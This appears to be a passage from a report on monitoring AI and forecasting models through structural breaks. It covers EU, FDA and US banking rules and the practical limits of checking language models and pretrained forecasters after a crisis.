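The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on performance throughout a system's lifetime (*Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers*, 2024). High-risk systems include those that triage emergency patients or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A forecast of total bed demand would probably not count. The provider may be a software company that can't see a hospital's outcomes unless the hospital supplies them.

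The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026. It replaced a planned binding template for monitoring plans with guidance that includes a template. The law firm Steptoe summarises the new timetable for high-risk systems, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert provides the date in the first row.

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2026 | Monitoring and incident-reporting duties start for AI in some regulated products |
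| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the guidance and template |
| 2 December 2027 | Main requirements start for listed uses, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Main requirements start for AI in regulated products |

The first and last rows are hard to reconcile because monitoring is supposed to show whether a system still meets the main requirements, and those requirements will not apply to these products until 2028. The rules that define which systems are high-risk are also in the postponed part of the Act. If the guidance arrives on time, providers of listed systems will have three months between the template deadline and the start of their main obligations.

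The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan, which lets them make specified changes without a new application. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. A manufacturer could use a plan to get advance approval for recalibrating a model in a crisis and returning to the earlier version afterwards. The plan would be less useful for a change that nobody foresaw, such as adding an input for a new vaccine.

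In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use, including how to detect drift. The request imposed no requirements. US law excludes software for hospital administrative support from the definition of a medical device, so a bed forecast used only for planning would normally fall outside medical device rules.

In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes monitoring as a check on whether a model still performs as expected when clients, products, data or market conditions change. It recommends comparing predictions with outcomes, setting performance thresholds and naming the people responsible for each task. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of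 the developers and influential enough to get the model changed. These principles also apply to models bought from vendors.

The guidance would support most of the plan above but does not require banks to adopt any of it. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for not following the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions.

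The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and a third agency. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the types excluded from the guidance. In November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners, intended mainly for generative and agentic systems. Following an executive order, the framework uses the term "super intelligence" for all AI, including ordinary AI.

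Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that, under the OCC's framework, a bank may document when it would suspend a system and test its fallback. The bank may also monitor rare, harmful failures alongside average performance, which would help if a structural break affected only a few customers at first. The framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks.

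### Language models and pretrained forecasting models

Recent tests do not show how a general-purpose language model or a pretrained forecasting model performs across a structural break. The San Diego test of TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, used only data from after the acute phase of the pandemic. The 2026 language-model experiment by Zhang and colleagues tested an artificial change. The 2026 study at Perth Children's Hospital covered the pandemic, but it used a language model only to process triage notes, and its bed-forecast errors are for the whole system. The error sizes from hospital and electricity models therefore may not apply to language models or pretrained forecasting models, although some of the same causes of error do.

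A language model learns from text up to a cut-off date. If that date falls during a crisis, the model may describe emergency rules as current after they have ended. Giving the model up-to-date documents can correct this for facts the documents contain, but is less certain to correct assumptions nobody has written down, such as how willing people are to go to hospital.

A pretrained forecasting model usually takes recent observations as input and continues the series without refitting. Like a model trained on a moving window, it keeps using crisis data after the crisis ends. If a hospital supplies the last 512 days of visits, crisis days will remain in the input for about 17 months after the crisis. The hospital can drop the data from before the break without retraining the model, but the model then has few observations for estimating the new level and seasonal pattern.

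Testing such a model on a past crisis is also difficult. If the model was pretrained on data up to 2023, those data may include the collapse and recovery of 2020 in hundreds of other series, or even in the test series itself. Its forecasts for April 2020 could then be more accurate than any that were possible at the time. A fair test needs a model whose training data end before the break, but a vendor may not disclose exactly what those data contain.

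Monitoring is harder when outputs have no clear right answer. A hospital knows whether it admitted a patient, but someone has to read a generated summary of the patient's notes to find out whether it is accurate. Suppose staff check 100 randomly chosen summaries a week and normally find errors in 5%. The standard error of the weekly rate is 2.2 percentage points, so a rise to 10% would probably show up within a week or two. A rise to 6% would take about 19 weeks to reach two standard errors.

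A second language model can check many more summaries than people can, but if both models learned from text written during the crisis, the checker may approve answers based on rules that have since ended. Human checks of a small random sample can reveal this and correct the checker's estimate of the error rate, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues.

Vendor updates can also change the model while the world stays the same. If an update arrives in the same month that a policy ends, either could cause a rise in errors. An organisation can separate the two effects by keeping a private set of old cases with known answers and running both versions of the model on old and new cases.

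| Version | Old cases | New cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 6% | 11% |
| New | 6% | 7% |

The old version makes more errors on new cases, so the cases have changed. The new version handles old cases as well as the old version does and avoids most of the extra errors on new ones. Without the old version's results on new cases, staff would see only a rise in the error rate from 6% to 7% and could miss how much the work had changed. They might then expect another model with the old version's knowledge to keep working. The old cases have to stay private, because a vendor could otherwise train the new version on them and make it look better than it is.

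Many organisations can also depend on the same vendor. Bholat and colleagues warned that if banks used the same model and it failed for all of them, the whole financial system could be at risk. The sepsis alerts rose across several American health systems within weeks of their first COVID-19 cases, although the change varied more among smaller hospitals. A fallback from the same vendor may fail at the same time as the main model, so one that the organisation can run itself is safer. The contract should also keep the old version available for several months after each update, so that staff can compare the two and switch back if necessary.
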